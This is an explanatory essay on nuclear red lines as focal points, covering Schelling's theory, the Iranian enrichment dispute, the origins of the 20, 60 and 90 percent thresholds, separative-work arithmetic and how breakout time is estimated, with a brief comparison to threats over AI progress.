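# Nuclear red lines as focal points: enrichment levels, breakout time and the comparison with AI progress

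## What a red line is and why it needs a point that stands out

In diplomacy, a red line is a limit that one government sets on another's conduct, backed by a threat of punishment. A nuclear red line usually depends on a marker, a measurable point in a weapons programme's progress that all sides can name, such as uranium of a certain purity or a stockpile of a certain weight. Iran is the main case. American and Israeli leaders argued for more than a decade over which marker in its uranium programme should trigger an attack, and their forces attacked in June 2025 and February 2026. Robinson, Diehl and Pack (2014), in *Crossing the Red Line*, observe that the phrase is fairly new in foreign policy but the practice is as old as threats. They class red lines as coercive diplomacy, the use of threatened force to reach a political goal.

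### Threat and assurance

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that a threat works only if the victim is also assured that he can escape the pain by complying. Someone who expects to suffer whatever he does has no reason to obey. *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter, gives the example of a gunman who warns, "One more step and I shoot." The warning deters only a listener who believes standing still will save him.

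A red line therefore depends on two beliefs, and either can fail. Suppose Israel threatens to attack if Iran enriches uranium to 90 percent. Iran's leaders must believe that Israel will attack at 90 percent and that it won't attack at 60. If they expect an attack either way, the threat backfires. Schelling noted that an enemy who expects to be hit regardless has more incentive to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner. A government close to a bomb may see crossing the line as its best protection.

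The assurance also has a drawback for the threatener, since a line at 90 percent enrichment in effect permits the other side to stay at 60 percent. Guzansky (2013), in *Thin Red Lines*, makes the related point that a clear line constrains the side that draws it as well as the adversary.

The success of a red line depends heavily on whether it requires the other state to refrain or to act. In *Coercion Theory*, a 2020 primer for military officers, Biddle distinguishes deterrence, which aims to keep an adversary from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make it do something or stop. Compellence is harder because a state that gives way under pressure does so publicly, while a state that refrains can say it never meant to go further. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five sets of empirical results and concluded that compellence succeeds only about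 35 percent of the time. The figure depends on how each researcher codes the cases, but studies usually find low success rates.

"Do not go above 60 percent" is a deterrent demand, and Iran could have met it by leaving its centrifuges as they were. CSIS, a Washington research institute, says in *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* that in the February 2026 talks the United States instead wanted all of Iran's enriched uranium sent abroad. Such a demand needs a deadline and a believable promise that a second demand will not follow.

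Nigel Gould-Davies, writing about Western fears of provoking Russia, calls the red line a bad metaphor because what states say they will not accept, and even what they believe they will not accept, can change radically and quickly. He cites President Barack Obama's 2012 warning about chemical weapons in Syria. The Syrian government used them on a large scale a year later, and the United States did not strike. He seems right that intentions can change in this way, but that is also a reason to tie a threat to a point that neither side can quietly redefine afterwards.

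### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) used a set of puzzles to explore why some points hold. In one, two people must meet in New York City on a given day, but they haven't agreed on a place and cannot communicate. Most of the people he asked around New Haven, Connecticut, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When he also asked for a time, nearly all said noon.

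Grand Central is the correct answer only because enough people give it. Each person goes there because he expects the other to go there, and expects the other to be reasoning about him in the same way. Schelling called such an option a focal point. It needs salience, which means standing out from the nearby alternatives, and being the only one of its kind helps a great deal. On a map with a single house and many crossroads, the eleven people who headed for the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. Schelling called his sample of a few dozen people at most unscientific. It shows that people can coordinate in this way, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

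Those players wanted the same thing, but adversaries don't, so Schelling next added a conflict of interest. He gave three players the letters A, B and C and asked each to write down all three letters in some order, without talking. If the three lists matched, the player whose letter came first won $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Otherwise, nobody won anything. Alphabetical order gives C the smallest prize, yet 14 of the 16 players holding C wrote it, along with 9 of 12 A's and 10 of 12 B's. At those rates, three randomly chosen players would agree on ABC about 55 percent of the time, while players who chose their orders at random would match only one time in 36. C accepts a dollar because the other two are unlikely to pick any order that pays C more.

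In a military version, two commanders each secretly drew the line their troops would occupy on a map with a river across it. If the lines overlapped or left a gap, there was a battle. Of the 22 players on one side, 14 followed the river exactly. The 15 players across both sides who avoided the river drew 14 different lines.

Schelling argued that focal points matter even when the parties can talk openly, as governments do when they announce red lines. Both sides usually prefer a range of outcomes to a breakdown. Each would concede within that range if pressed, and each knows the other would too, so something has to convince both that the concessions have ended. A bargainer who drops from 60 percent to 50 can hold there, but if he drops to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding. He can defend a focal point by asking "If not here, where?", but most points on a scale can't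 be defended that way.

If an Israeli prime minister announced that 63 percent enrichment means war, everyone would understand the threat. But they would doubt that a government that had tolerated 62 percent would fight over one more point, and they would wonder whether it might tolerate 64 as well. Declaring a line makes it known, but other people will expect the government to fight over it only if the line stands out from the levels around it.

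### Why "none" holds better than "some"

The best-known example is poison gas, which the European powers did not use against each other's armies in the Second World War. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints Schelling's account of this from *Arms and Influence*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed chemical weapons in war, but Schelling thought it only supplied a rule that both sides could keep if they chose, and that they kept it for fear of retaliation in kind. Armies might instead have used gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these limits might have been more even-handed. But each would have raised questions about how much gas was allowed, where and in what circumstances, which the enemies could hardly negotiate during the war, whereas "no gas" needed no definitions.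 Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons, arguing that if a war may include ten of them, it is hard to say why it may not include eleven.

Schelling called the world of limited war "a lumpy, discrete world", in which adversaries recognise differences of kind far more easily than differences of degree. For enrichment, the equivalent of the ban on gas is zero, the most salient number on the scale. CSIS records President Donald Trump saying on 27 February 2026, "I say no enrichment. Not 20 percent, 30 percent." But zero was also the number Iran was least willing to accept, and that same week its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, insisted on a right to peaceful nuclear energy that included enrichment. Salience can settle where a line lies, but it doesn't make the other side willing to stay behind it. The ban on gas bound both sides, while a ban on enrichment would have bound only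 Iran.

### Uranium, centrifuges and the distance to a bomb

Only about 0.7 percent of the atoms in natural uranium are U-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest are the slightly heavier U-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, cylinders that spin very fast. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle richer in U-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects many of them, each passing its richer gas to the next.

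Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent. At 20 percent and above, the material counts as highly enriched uranium. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent or more, which specialists call weapons-grade. The same kind of centrifuge can produce all of these levels, and enriching to 60 percent takes most of the work needed to reach 90.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, keeps account of declared nuclear material and sends inspectors to check it, a system called safeguards. The agency's reference amount is the "significant quantity", at which it can no longer rule out the possibility of a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of U-235.

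Breakout time, the figure that politicians quote most, is the estimated time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It excludes weaponisation, which means turning that uranium into a device that explodes. Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, put Iran's breakout time at probably as little as a month, but thought that a weapon deliverable by missile would take another year or two. JINSA's *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), from an American institute that advocates close military ties with Israel, cites an estimate given to Congress of "several months" to assemble a usable weapon. These estimates may differ partly because a crude device is easier to build than a warhead that fits on a missile.

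A long disagreement between Obama and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, stemmed from how much weight to put on this gap. According to an article summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, it rested on an assumption about testing. If a state can trust an untested bomb, a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is nearly as good as a weapon, so the line has to come early. If the state would want to test first, there is more time and a later line is safe. The article argues for Obama's later line because Iran is very unlikely to build an untested arsenal.

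Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but, as Brewer and Miller stress, they do not track work on the weapon itself, which is much harder to detect and to stop. If a government tied its threat to that work, the line might be crossed without anyone noticing. This pushes governments towards lines drawn around material, even when they fear the weapon. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, regards this habit as a mistake and argues that a preference for tangible indicators drew attention away from what Iran's leaders wanted. He may well be right about that effect, but it is even harder to tie a threat to goals, since no inspector can report the day they change.

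### Salami slicing

Salami slicing means advancing by steps that are each too small to provoke a response. Schelling credited its invention to children. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little. No step is very different from what his parents have just allowed, and soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

A state can expand enrichment in small steps. It can raise the percentage, let the stockpile grow, add centrifuges or install faster ones, or do a little of each. The Washington Times (2026) describes Iran gradually passing the 2015 nuclear agreement's limits on enrichment and stockpile size, until it was enriching to 60 percent despite a cap of 3.67 percent. Threatening war is a poor way to deter any one of these steps, because war is far out of proportion to it. A salient marker helps by making one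 step look different from the others, so a government that ignores that step visibly concedes something.

The tactic can fail, as Schelling pointed out. The Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba for a long time before it went further than the United States would tolerate, with the missiles of 1962. He thought a state unable to define its commitments exactly might gain from a reputation for occasionally reacting when it did not have to. Such a reputation would make small steps riskier, but it also weakens the assurance, because a state that may be punished below the line has less reason to stay below it.

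### Preventive and pre-emptive force

A pre-emptive attack forestalls one that the enemy is about to launch, while a preventive attack stops a rival from gaining a capability that it might use later. Governments tend to call their attacks pre-emptive, because far more lawyers accept a right of self-defence against an imminent attack than against a distant one. The American news programme Good Morning America called Israel's strikes of June 2025 "preemptive" in its timeline. The United States and Israel used the same word for their joint attack of 28 February 2026, according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026). FDD's *Joint Attack on Iran Launched by U.S. and Israel* (2026) quotes Trump as giving the aim as "eliminating imminent threats".

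As far as the nuclear programme was the reason, both attacks fit the definition of prevention better, because Iran had no nuclear weapon to launch. A threat to bomb a country for enriching past a certain level is also a threat of preventive attack. Prevention is harder to time than pre-emption. A state can time a pre-emptive attack by signs such as missiles being fuelled or troops massing at a border. When a capability grows week by week, no particular day stands out as the one to act on, and there is always a case for waiting another day. A marker, such as a set enrichment level, gives the state a definite point at which to act.

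### The Iranian case in outline

Netanyahu drew his line on a diagram of a bomb at the United Nations in September 2012. Under the 2015 agreement known as the JCPOA, Iran accepted limits on its programme, including a 3.67 percent cap on enrichment, in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and from 2021 it enriched to 60 percent. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and during the 12-day war the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium, about 440 kilograms, probably survived out of reach, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire has held since 8 April. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where an underground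 enrichment site at Isfahan was or whether it held nuclear material, as The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported.

The same questions arise for artificial intelligence if one government ever wants to stop another's progress by threatening force. The government making the threat would need a point in AI development that stands out and that outsiders can measure, and its rival would have to be able to believe that stopping short of that point is safe.

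## Where the 20, 60 and 90 percent markers come from

Enrichment is a continuous scale, and nothing special happens inside a centrifuge at 20, 60 or 90 percent. People settled on those numbers for different reasons, only some of them technical. The percentages are also a poor guide to effort. Although 20 is less than a quarter of 90, a state that has enriched uranium to 20 percent has done about nine tenths of the work needed to reach 90 percent.

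### Why most of the work comes early

The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis explains this by counting atoms, in an example that Arms Control Wonk's *Bibi's Bomb* (2012) repeats. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are U-235. Removing 860 of the others leaves 140 atoms, so the seven make up 5 percent. Removing another 105 leaves 35 atoms, which brings U-235 to 20 percent. Removing 27 more leaves eight, which brings it close to 90 percent. (A "correction" on the same page changes the 27 to 34, but this is wrong because it compares U-235 with U-238 alone, while the earlier steps compare it with all the atoms.) By the same count, about 12 atoms remain at 60 percent, so reaching 90 percent means removing only about four more.

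The count illustrates only the shape of the process. Taken literally, it would put 87 percent of the work before 5 percent enrichment, which is too high. Centrifuges cannot pick out unwanted atoms one at a time, and some U-235 always leaves with the waste, which engineers call tails.

Specialists measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU, pronounced "swoo". Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, traces the unit to an unpublished paper that the physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1941. The formula is:

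SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of U-235 in each. V is the "value function":

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The separative work is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in. Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls derived the function in 1942 from the change in entropy, a measure of disorder, caused by a small separation. They divided that change by x(1 − x) because effort spent on pairs of identical atoms, which cannot be separated, is wasted. Bernstein, himself a physicist, could not see why this reasoning should apply to a centrifuge, which does not work on pairs. He accepted the result, which everyone in the field uses, but stressed that it gives the minimum work and real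 machines need more.

One example is making one kilogram of uranium at 90 percent U-235 from natural uranium (0.711 percent), with tails, or waste, at 0.3 percent. Enrichment conserves both the total uranium and the U-235, so the percentages determine the amounts. The feed is (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218.25 kilograms, of which 217.25 kilograms become tails. The values of V are 1.7578 for the product, 5.7713 for the tails and 4.8689 for the feed. The work is 1.7578 + 217.25 × 5.7713 − 218.25 × 4.8689, or about 193 SWU.

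The separative work needed to enrich uranium depends on how much uranium-235 is left in the tails. *Another Dirac* (Bernstein, 2010) gives 232 SWU for a kilogram at 95 percent with tails of 0.25 percent, but only 172 SWU if the operator lets the tails rise to 0.5 percent and uses more natural uranium. Bernstein compares the choice to squeezing oranges, since someone with plenty of cheap oranges can squeeze each one less hard and use more of them.

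The same formula gives the work needed to reach each lower level. The table lists that work for the 0.9 kilograms of U-235 in that final kilogram, again with tails of 0.3 percent. The first row is the enrichment limit Iran accepted in the 2015 agreement.

| Enrichment | Uranium containing 0.9 kg of U-235 | Work done so far | Share of the work to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 24.5 kg | 114 SWU | 59% |
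| 5% | 18 kg | 130 SWU | 67% |
| 20% | 4.5 kg | 172 SWU | 89% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 97% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

Writers usually round the share of the work toward weapons-grade uranium already done to 70 percent at 5 percent enrichment and 90 percent at 20 percent enrichment. Netanyahu's 2012 diagram showed the same figures, 70 and 90 percent, which many viewers took for enrichment levels. The shares change little with the assumptions. In Bernstein's example, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 95 percent takes 232 separative work units (SWU) starting from natural uranium, 72 starting from 4.4 percent, and under 23 starting from just below 20 percent.

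The work falls off so fast partly because less and less uranium is left to process, as the second column shows. Separating each kilogram also takes more work when U-235 is scarce, because the value function curves most sharply there. Splitting a kilogram of natural uranium into two halves that differ by a tenth of a percentage point takes about 500 times as much work as the same split at 20 percent. Bernstein compares this to finding needles in a haystack, which is easier when there are more of them.

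None of this singles out 20 percent. The curve of cumulative work that the physicist Sidney Drell and colleagues published in 1993 flattens gradually, including around 20, where Lewis sees a "knee". A state at 10 percent has already done about 81 percent of the work, so someone with only the curve to go by could defend a line at 10 or 15 about as well as one at 20.

### A compromise about research reactors

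Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, traced the 20 percent line to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, under the name Atoms for Peace. In August 1954, the National Security Council approved exports of fuel for research reactors, provided it was "of less than weapons grade". Hafstad pointed out that the phrase had no official definition.

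He had two technical estimates. Uranium enriched to less than about 5 percent could not support a nuclear explosion in any amount. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory thought uranium enriched to 10 percent was unsuitable for any practical weapon, and Hafstad called that level safe in any quantity. These estimates made 10 percent the obvious limit.

Hafstad went up to 20 percent so that the fuel would be practical for research reactors. American research reactors ran on fuel enriched to about 93 percent, which the government did not intend to export. A reactor designed for 20 percent fuel would need only about a fifth to a quarter more U-235, and Hafstad expected it not to be much more expensive or less useful. He accepted that someone might conceivably make a weapon from such fuel, though it would "require the utmost ingenuity". To cover that risk, he proposed a second limit, on the total weight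 of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent that any one country could hold.

The weight limit did not last. Hafstad had assumed that most customers would want very small reactors, but American companies sold larger ones, and a single reactor could hold nearly the whole allowance. In 1958 the United States dropped the 20 percent limit too and began exporting weapon-grade fuel. By 1978 it had shipped almost 18 tons of highly enriched uranium for research reactors. Worries about proliferation then led it to start converting those reactors back to fuel below 20 percent, but nobody revived the weight limit, which Brown and Glaser describe as "later forgotten". An international study in 1980 called 20 percent "a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to use in weapons, a claim Hafstad had never made for the percentage alone.

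The Atomic Energy Commission also used 20 percent in its domestic security rules, which it drew up after a study in the mid-1960s and which exempted any quantity of uranium enriched below that level (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, *Science*, 2024). Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adopted the same threshold in 1979. The reasons remain classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators saw little danger in the small amounts at research reactors and expected plutonium, a more attractive bomb material, to become the main reactor fuel.

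The 20 percent line gained some technical support half a century after it was set. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, compared fuels from slightly enriched to weapon-grade, counting both the fresh uranium each reactor needed and the plutonium that built up in its used fuel. Lower enrichment makes the uranium less useful for weapons, but it leaves more U-238 in the fuel, and reactors turn some of that into plutonium. His analysis supported a limit just under 20 percent, so the number is not arbitrary, at least for research reactors.

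The IAEA now applies different accounting rules to uranium enriched above and below 20 percent. It classes uranium below that level as "indirect use" material, meaning that a state would have to process it further before using it in a weapon. A government that draws a red line at 20 percent can therefore point to a category that inspectors already use and that Iran itself reports under.

No amount of uranium enriched to less than 5 or 6 percent will explode. This is the only threshold that comes directly from physics. It has had a much smaller role than the others, although the United States asked Pakistan to stay at 5 percent in the 1980s.

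### The dispute over fuel just under 20 percent

Once a threshold exists, people go right up to it. Designers of many new reactors want fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, because more U-235 makes almost any design easier and going over 20 would bring political trouble. The industry calls fuel between 10 and 20 percent high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. A single reactor may need hundreds or thousands of kilograms of it, far more than the research reactors Hafstad had in mind.

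Kemp and colleagues argue that this reopens the gap that his weight limit was supposed to close. They estimate that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could be used in a practical weapon, and they want power reactor fuel kept below a limit of 10 to 12 percent. If that isn't done, they want operators to guard large quantities of HALEU as strictly as weapons-usable material. They warn that widespread use of HALEU would erase the "sharp distinction between peaceful and nonpeaceful nuclear programs".

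Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the case unconvincing. They doubt that the formula behind the estimate holds for uranium enriched so little. They also reexamined the testimony of J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, which Kemp and colleagues had cited. Mark told Congress in 1984 that a weapon was conceivable down to 10 percent, but he said this was possible "on paper" and came with "quite tremendous" penalties. He also warned against dividing uranium into black and white categories.

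Kemp and colleagues wrote that a lower threshold would have "only modest economic consequences" for many reactor designs, and cited the proceedings of a workshop on very small reactors. Cosgrove and Read's other objection is that some of the smallest reactors would become unworkable. So would fast reactors, which need a higher concentration of fissile material, unless they switched to plutonium. That switch could create a worse proliferation problem than the one the limit was meant to solve.

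Cosgrove and Read are more convincing on costs, because one sentence and a workshop paper are weak support for a rule that would affect a whole industry. Outsiders can't settle much of the weapons question because the calculations that would decide it are secret. Both sides want the government to review the risk. In January 2025, Hruby (2025) wrote in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* that her agency, which runs the American weapons laboratories, was completing plans to commission a report from the National Academies. Lyman (2025) still thought that the risks had not received adequate attention, as he wrote in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*. Meanwhile, the Energy Department had awarded two companies $1.8 billion to build capacity for HALEU fuel, according to a 2026 report by the GAO, Congress's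 audit office.

The American Nuclear Society (2024) raised a different objection, that governments had agreed these definitions through the IAEA and one country should not change them alone. The society is an industry body with its own reasons for objecting, but the point matters for red lines. If the United States alone moved the threshold to 12 percent, the new line might be technically sounder, but other governments would still be using 20. On the other hand, if dozens of countries end up with tons of fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, the 20 percent line will still be easy to recognise but will give much less warning.

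### How 60 percent became a marker

Unlike 20 percent, 60 percent does not appear in any treaty or safeguards category. It entered the Iranian dispute on 22 February 2021, when Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei said that Iran might enrich to that level for "nuclear propulsion and other activities", according to Iran Watch's *Iran to Increase Uranium Enrichment to 60% If Needed* (2021). On 11 April saboteurs damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz, and two days later Iran announced that it would start enriching to 60 percent. President Hassan Rouhani called the decision a response to the sabotage, IRNA's *Iran Begins 60 Percent Uranium Enrichment* (2021) reported. Iran's envoy to the IAEA gave a third reason, that it would improve the country's medical isotopes, according to the conflict-research organisation Crisis Group.

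SIPRI's *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?*, published that spring, found no realistic use for the material. It nonetheless called 60 "not an arbitrary choice", because Iran had probably arranged its centrifuges to enrich in stages, first to 20 percent, then to 60, then to 90. If so, 60 was a natural place to pause. But Iran did not follow those stages at the start. World Nuclear News' *Iran begins enriching uranium to 60%* quotes the envoy as saying that Iran was feeding uranium enriched to up to 5 percent into the two groups of centrifuges that made the 60 percent product. The plant's layout may help explain why Iran chose 60 percent, but it did not require that choice.

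SIPRI interpreted Iran's decision to enrich to 60 percent mainly as a political message that it had gone as far as it could in response to provocations without making weapons-grade uranium. The message made sense only because everyone already recognised 90 percent as the next level. Iran seemed more interested in showing that it could reach 60 percent than in producing much. It began at 9 grams an hour, or about a kilogram every five days, and almost immediately announced a cut to 5 grams an hour.

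Over the next four years Iran kept enriching to 60 percent, and its stockpile of that material grew. The IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms just before the June 2025 attacks. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), so that figure still describes June 2025. By then governments were bargaining over "the 60 percent stockpile" by name. In March 2026 Araghchi offered on American television to dilute it, and called this a big concession.

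In *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, the Princeton physicist Goldston estimated that Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium at 60 percent had taken about 55,330 SWU to produce, roughly half of all the separative work in the country's enriched uranium. Raising the whole stock to 90 percent would take only 564 more. The first figure agrees with a simple calculation. With tails of 0.3 percent, each kilogram at 60 percent takes about 125 SWU, so the stock takes about 55,300. The second figure implies that 99 percent of the work was already done, slightly more than the 97 percent in the table. The difference comes from the last step, where Goldston's figure fits an operator who leaves much more U-235 in the waste to reduce the separative work.

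Enriching uranium to 60 percent therefore takes almost as much work as enriching it to 90 percent. The 60 percent level became a marker because Iran stopped there, announced it, and stayed there long enough for other governments to organise their demands around it. If Iran had chosen a different level in 2021, the marker could have been 50 or 70 percent.

### Why everyone recognises 90 percent

Even "weapons-grade" has no exact threshold. SIPRI writes that 90 percent is "generally considered" weapons-grade, and Goldston puts the term in quotation marks and adds "so-called". Arms Control Wonk gives the level as 90 or 93 percent, and Bernstein uses 95 in his examples. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its members to produce highly enriched uranium of any level for peaceful purposes, and the IAEA's category of highly enriched uranium covers everything from 20 percent up, with no further division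 at 90.

A weapon needs less material when the uranium is more highly enriched, so there is a technical reason to aim high. But the advantage and the work required both grow gradually. By the formula, a state that stopped at 85 percent would have done more than 99 percent of the work needed to reach 90. Having 90 percent enriched uranium also doesn't prove that a state wants a bomb, since the United States exported weapon-grade uranium as reactor fuel.

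People recognise the 90 percent marker because it is round, close to the enrichment level nuclear powers have used in their own weapons, and known as "weapons-grade". Journalists repeat it and sometimes overstate it, as the German broadcaster DW did in 2021 when it wrote that 90 percent was "required to make an atomic bomb". A bomb can be made with less enriched uranium, but the error hardly affects the number's use as a focal point. Iran's leaders could expect Washington and Israel to see a step past 90 as a decision to build a weapon, and both governments could expect Iran to know that. No state in Iran's position has an obvious reason to stop at 75 or 85, so disagreement over whether the boundary is 90 or 93 rarely matters in practice.

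Enrichment to 90 percent is a very late trigger for force, though. A government that waits for it lets its rival finish all but the last few percent of the work. If it acts at 20 percent instead, it has to justify an attack over a level of enrichment that research reactors around the world legally use in their fuel.

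## Turning a stockpile into weeks: how breakout time is estimated

An enrichment level alone is a poor measure of danger. A few grams of uranium at 60 percent are too little for a bomb, while a large plant with several tons at 3.5 percent could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one within months. Breakout time, the time needed to make that amount, also accounts for the size of the stock and the output of the centrifuges. Analysts estimate it by dividing the separative work still needed for one bomb by the work the centrifuges can do in a year, then converting the result to weeks or months.

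### The amount that counts as one bomb

Most analysts start from the IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kilograms of U-235. It takes 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent to contain that much. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, used a target of about 27 kilograms in the Washington Institute's 2015 fact sheet *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Other writers apply the 25 kilograms to the total weight of the uranium, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) does. This lowers the target, and so the breakout time, by a tenth.

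The IAEA uses the significant quantity to plan inspections, and the figure includes an allowance for material lost in manufacture. People often describe it as the amount, or the least amount, that a bomb requires, but Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, calls both descriptions wrong. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms, while the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4. Moore thinks lowering the IAEA's values would be politically difficult, because the agency would need more inspections and more money.

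A state might be able to build a weapon with much less than 25 kilograms. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, assumed 20 kilograms of 90 percent uranium per weapon, of which 16 would remain after losses in processing. The 16-kilogram figure comes from a bomb design that circulated on the nuclear black market, to which Iran had access. They also cite experts who think a moderately skilled designer could use 7 kilograms and get an explosion slightly smaller than Hiroshima's. Enrichment work is proportional to the amount of product, so assuming 20 kilograms instead of 27.8 shortens the estimated breakout time by more than a quarter.

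### Dividing the work by the machines

When Heinonen wrote, Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges of its first-generation model, the IR-1, and another 9,000 that were installed but idle. Each working machine did between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. Producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU, so at 1 SWU per machine:

5,000 SWU ÷ 9,000 SWU per year = 0.56 years, or 6.7 months

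Heinonen gave the answer as six to seven months. If each machine did only 0.75 SWU, it would be nearly nine.

Iran had no reason to start from natural uranium, however, because it already had between 7.5 and 8 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, enriched to 3.5 percent. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute calculated the saving with a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, assuming tails of 0.4 percent. The table applies Henderson's figures to 27.8 kilograms of 90 percent uranium and Heinonen's 9,000 machines. The last row uses the same formula but is hypothetical, since Iran had no 60 percent uranium in 2015.

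| Starting enrichment | Uranium fed in | Work for one significant quantity | Time with 9,000 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 8,000 kg | 4,730 SWU | 27 weeks |
| 3.67% | 760 kg | 1,760 SWU | 10 weeks |
| 19.75% | 129 kg | 490 SWU | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 120 SWU | 5 days |

Heinonen estimated that breakout from the 3.5 percent stock would take three months, a little longer than the figure in the table. If Iran switched on its idle machines and ran all 18,000, he estimated about three months from natural uranium and four to six weeks from the enriched stock. The Obama administration and most independent analysts were quoting two to three months at the time.

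### Losses and set-up time

The division describes an ideal plant. In practice, centrifuges break, and engineers have to rearrange cascades, which are connected groups of centrifuges, before they can enrich uranium to a higher level. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by the former inspector David Albright, spent several years simulating these problems with engineers at the University of Virginia. They modelled a four-step process that Pakistan developed under A. Q. Khan and that later reached Iran. It enriches natural uranium to 3.5 percent, then to 20, to 60 and finally to weapons-grade.

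A state with enough 3.5 percent enriched uranium can skip the first of the four enrichment steps. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, estimate that this takes 1,250 kilograms of gas enriched to 3.5 percent, or 900 kilograms enriched to 4.5 percent. With less, Iran would have to feed in some natural uranium and use all four steps to make part of the product. Breakout time therefore drops sharply when the stock passes roughly a ton, which is why news reports in 2020 treated 1,000 kilograms as a threshold.

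Their estimate for February 2020 shows how such a figure is calculated. Iran had 1,510 kilograms of enriched gas. They left out nearly 400 kilograms enriched to less than 2 percent, because using it would have meant modifying the cascades. They did not know the average enrichment of the rest, so they calculated breakout time for two levels. At 4.5 percent, it was 3.1 months with no set-up time. At 3.5 percent, it was 4.6 months, including about three weeks of set-up. They published the average, 3.8 months, which is more precise than their knowledge of the stock justified.

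They describe the result as a realistic worst case, the shortest time consistent with what outsiders know about the programme. They chose this over a best guess because they could not estimate the probabilities of all the ways a breakout might go wrong. This is a reasonable way to measure a risk, but "3.8 months" in a headline looks like a forecast.

Estimators can differ far more than this. During the negotiations that led to the 2015 agreement, a website with apparent links to Iran's government put breakout at no less than 18 months. Albright and Stricker, in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, took the Iranian figures and corrected them in stages:

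- The Iranian study raised the work needed from 6,000 to 10,000 SWU to allow for inefficiency, although it had already allowed for inefficiency in the output of each centrifuge. Using 6,000 SWU cut 12 to 18 months down to between 6.7 and 10.5.
- Starting from Iran's 3.5 percent stock instead of natural uranium cut the time to about a third, or 2.2 to 3.5 months.
- Counting the idle IR-1s as well as the working ones halved it again, to between 1.1 and 1.8 months.
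- Adding some weeks to rearrange the cascades brought it to two or three months. The Iranian study had allowed at least six months for this step, though Iranian officials had spoken of doing it in about a day.

Both sides had an interest in the answer, because Iran wanted to keep many more centrifuges than Albright's institute thought safe. The corrections are still mostly persuasive. Counting the same inefficiency twice is an error, and a government racing to build a bomb would use the enriched uranium it had. It is less certain that all the idle centrifuges would have run well.

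### Why the 2015 agreement aimed for a year

The American negotiators of the JCPOA started with a breakout time of at least a year and looked for limits that would produce it. Nephew, who helped negotiate the deal, writes in *The New Red Line on Iran Will Fail* (2019) that a year seemed a reasonable time, though not necessarily the minimum, for the whole US government to organise a response and make Iran stop.

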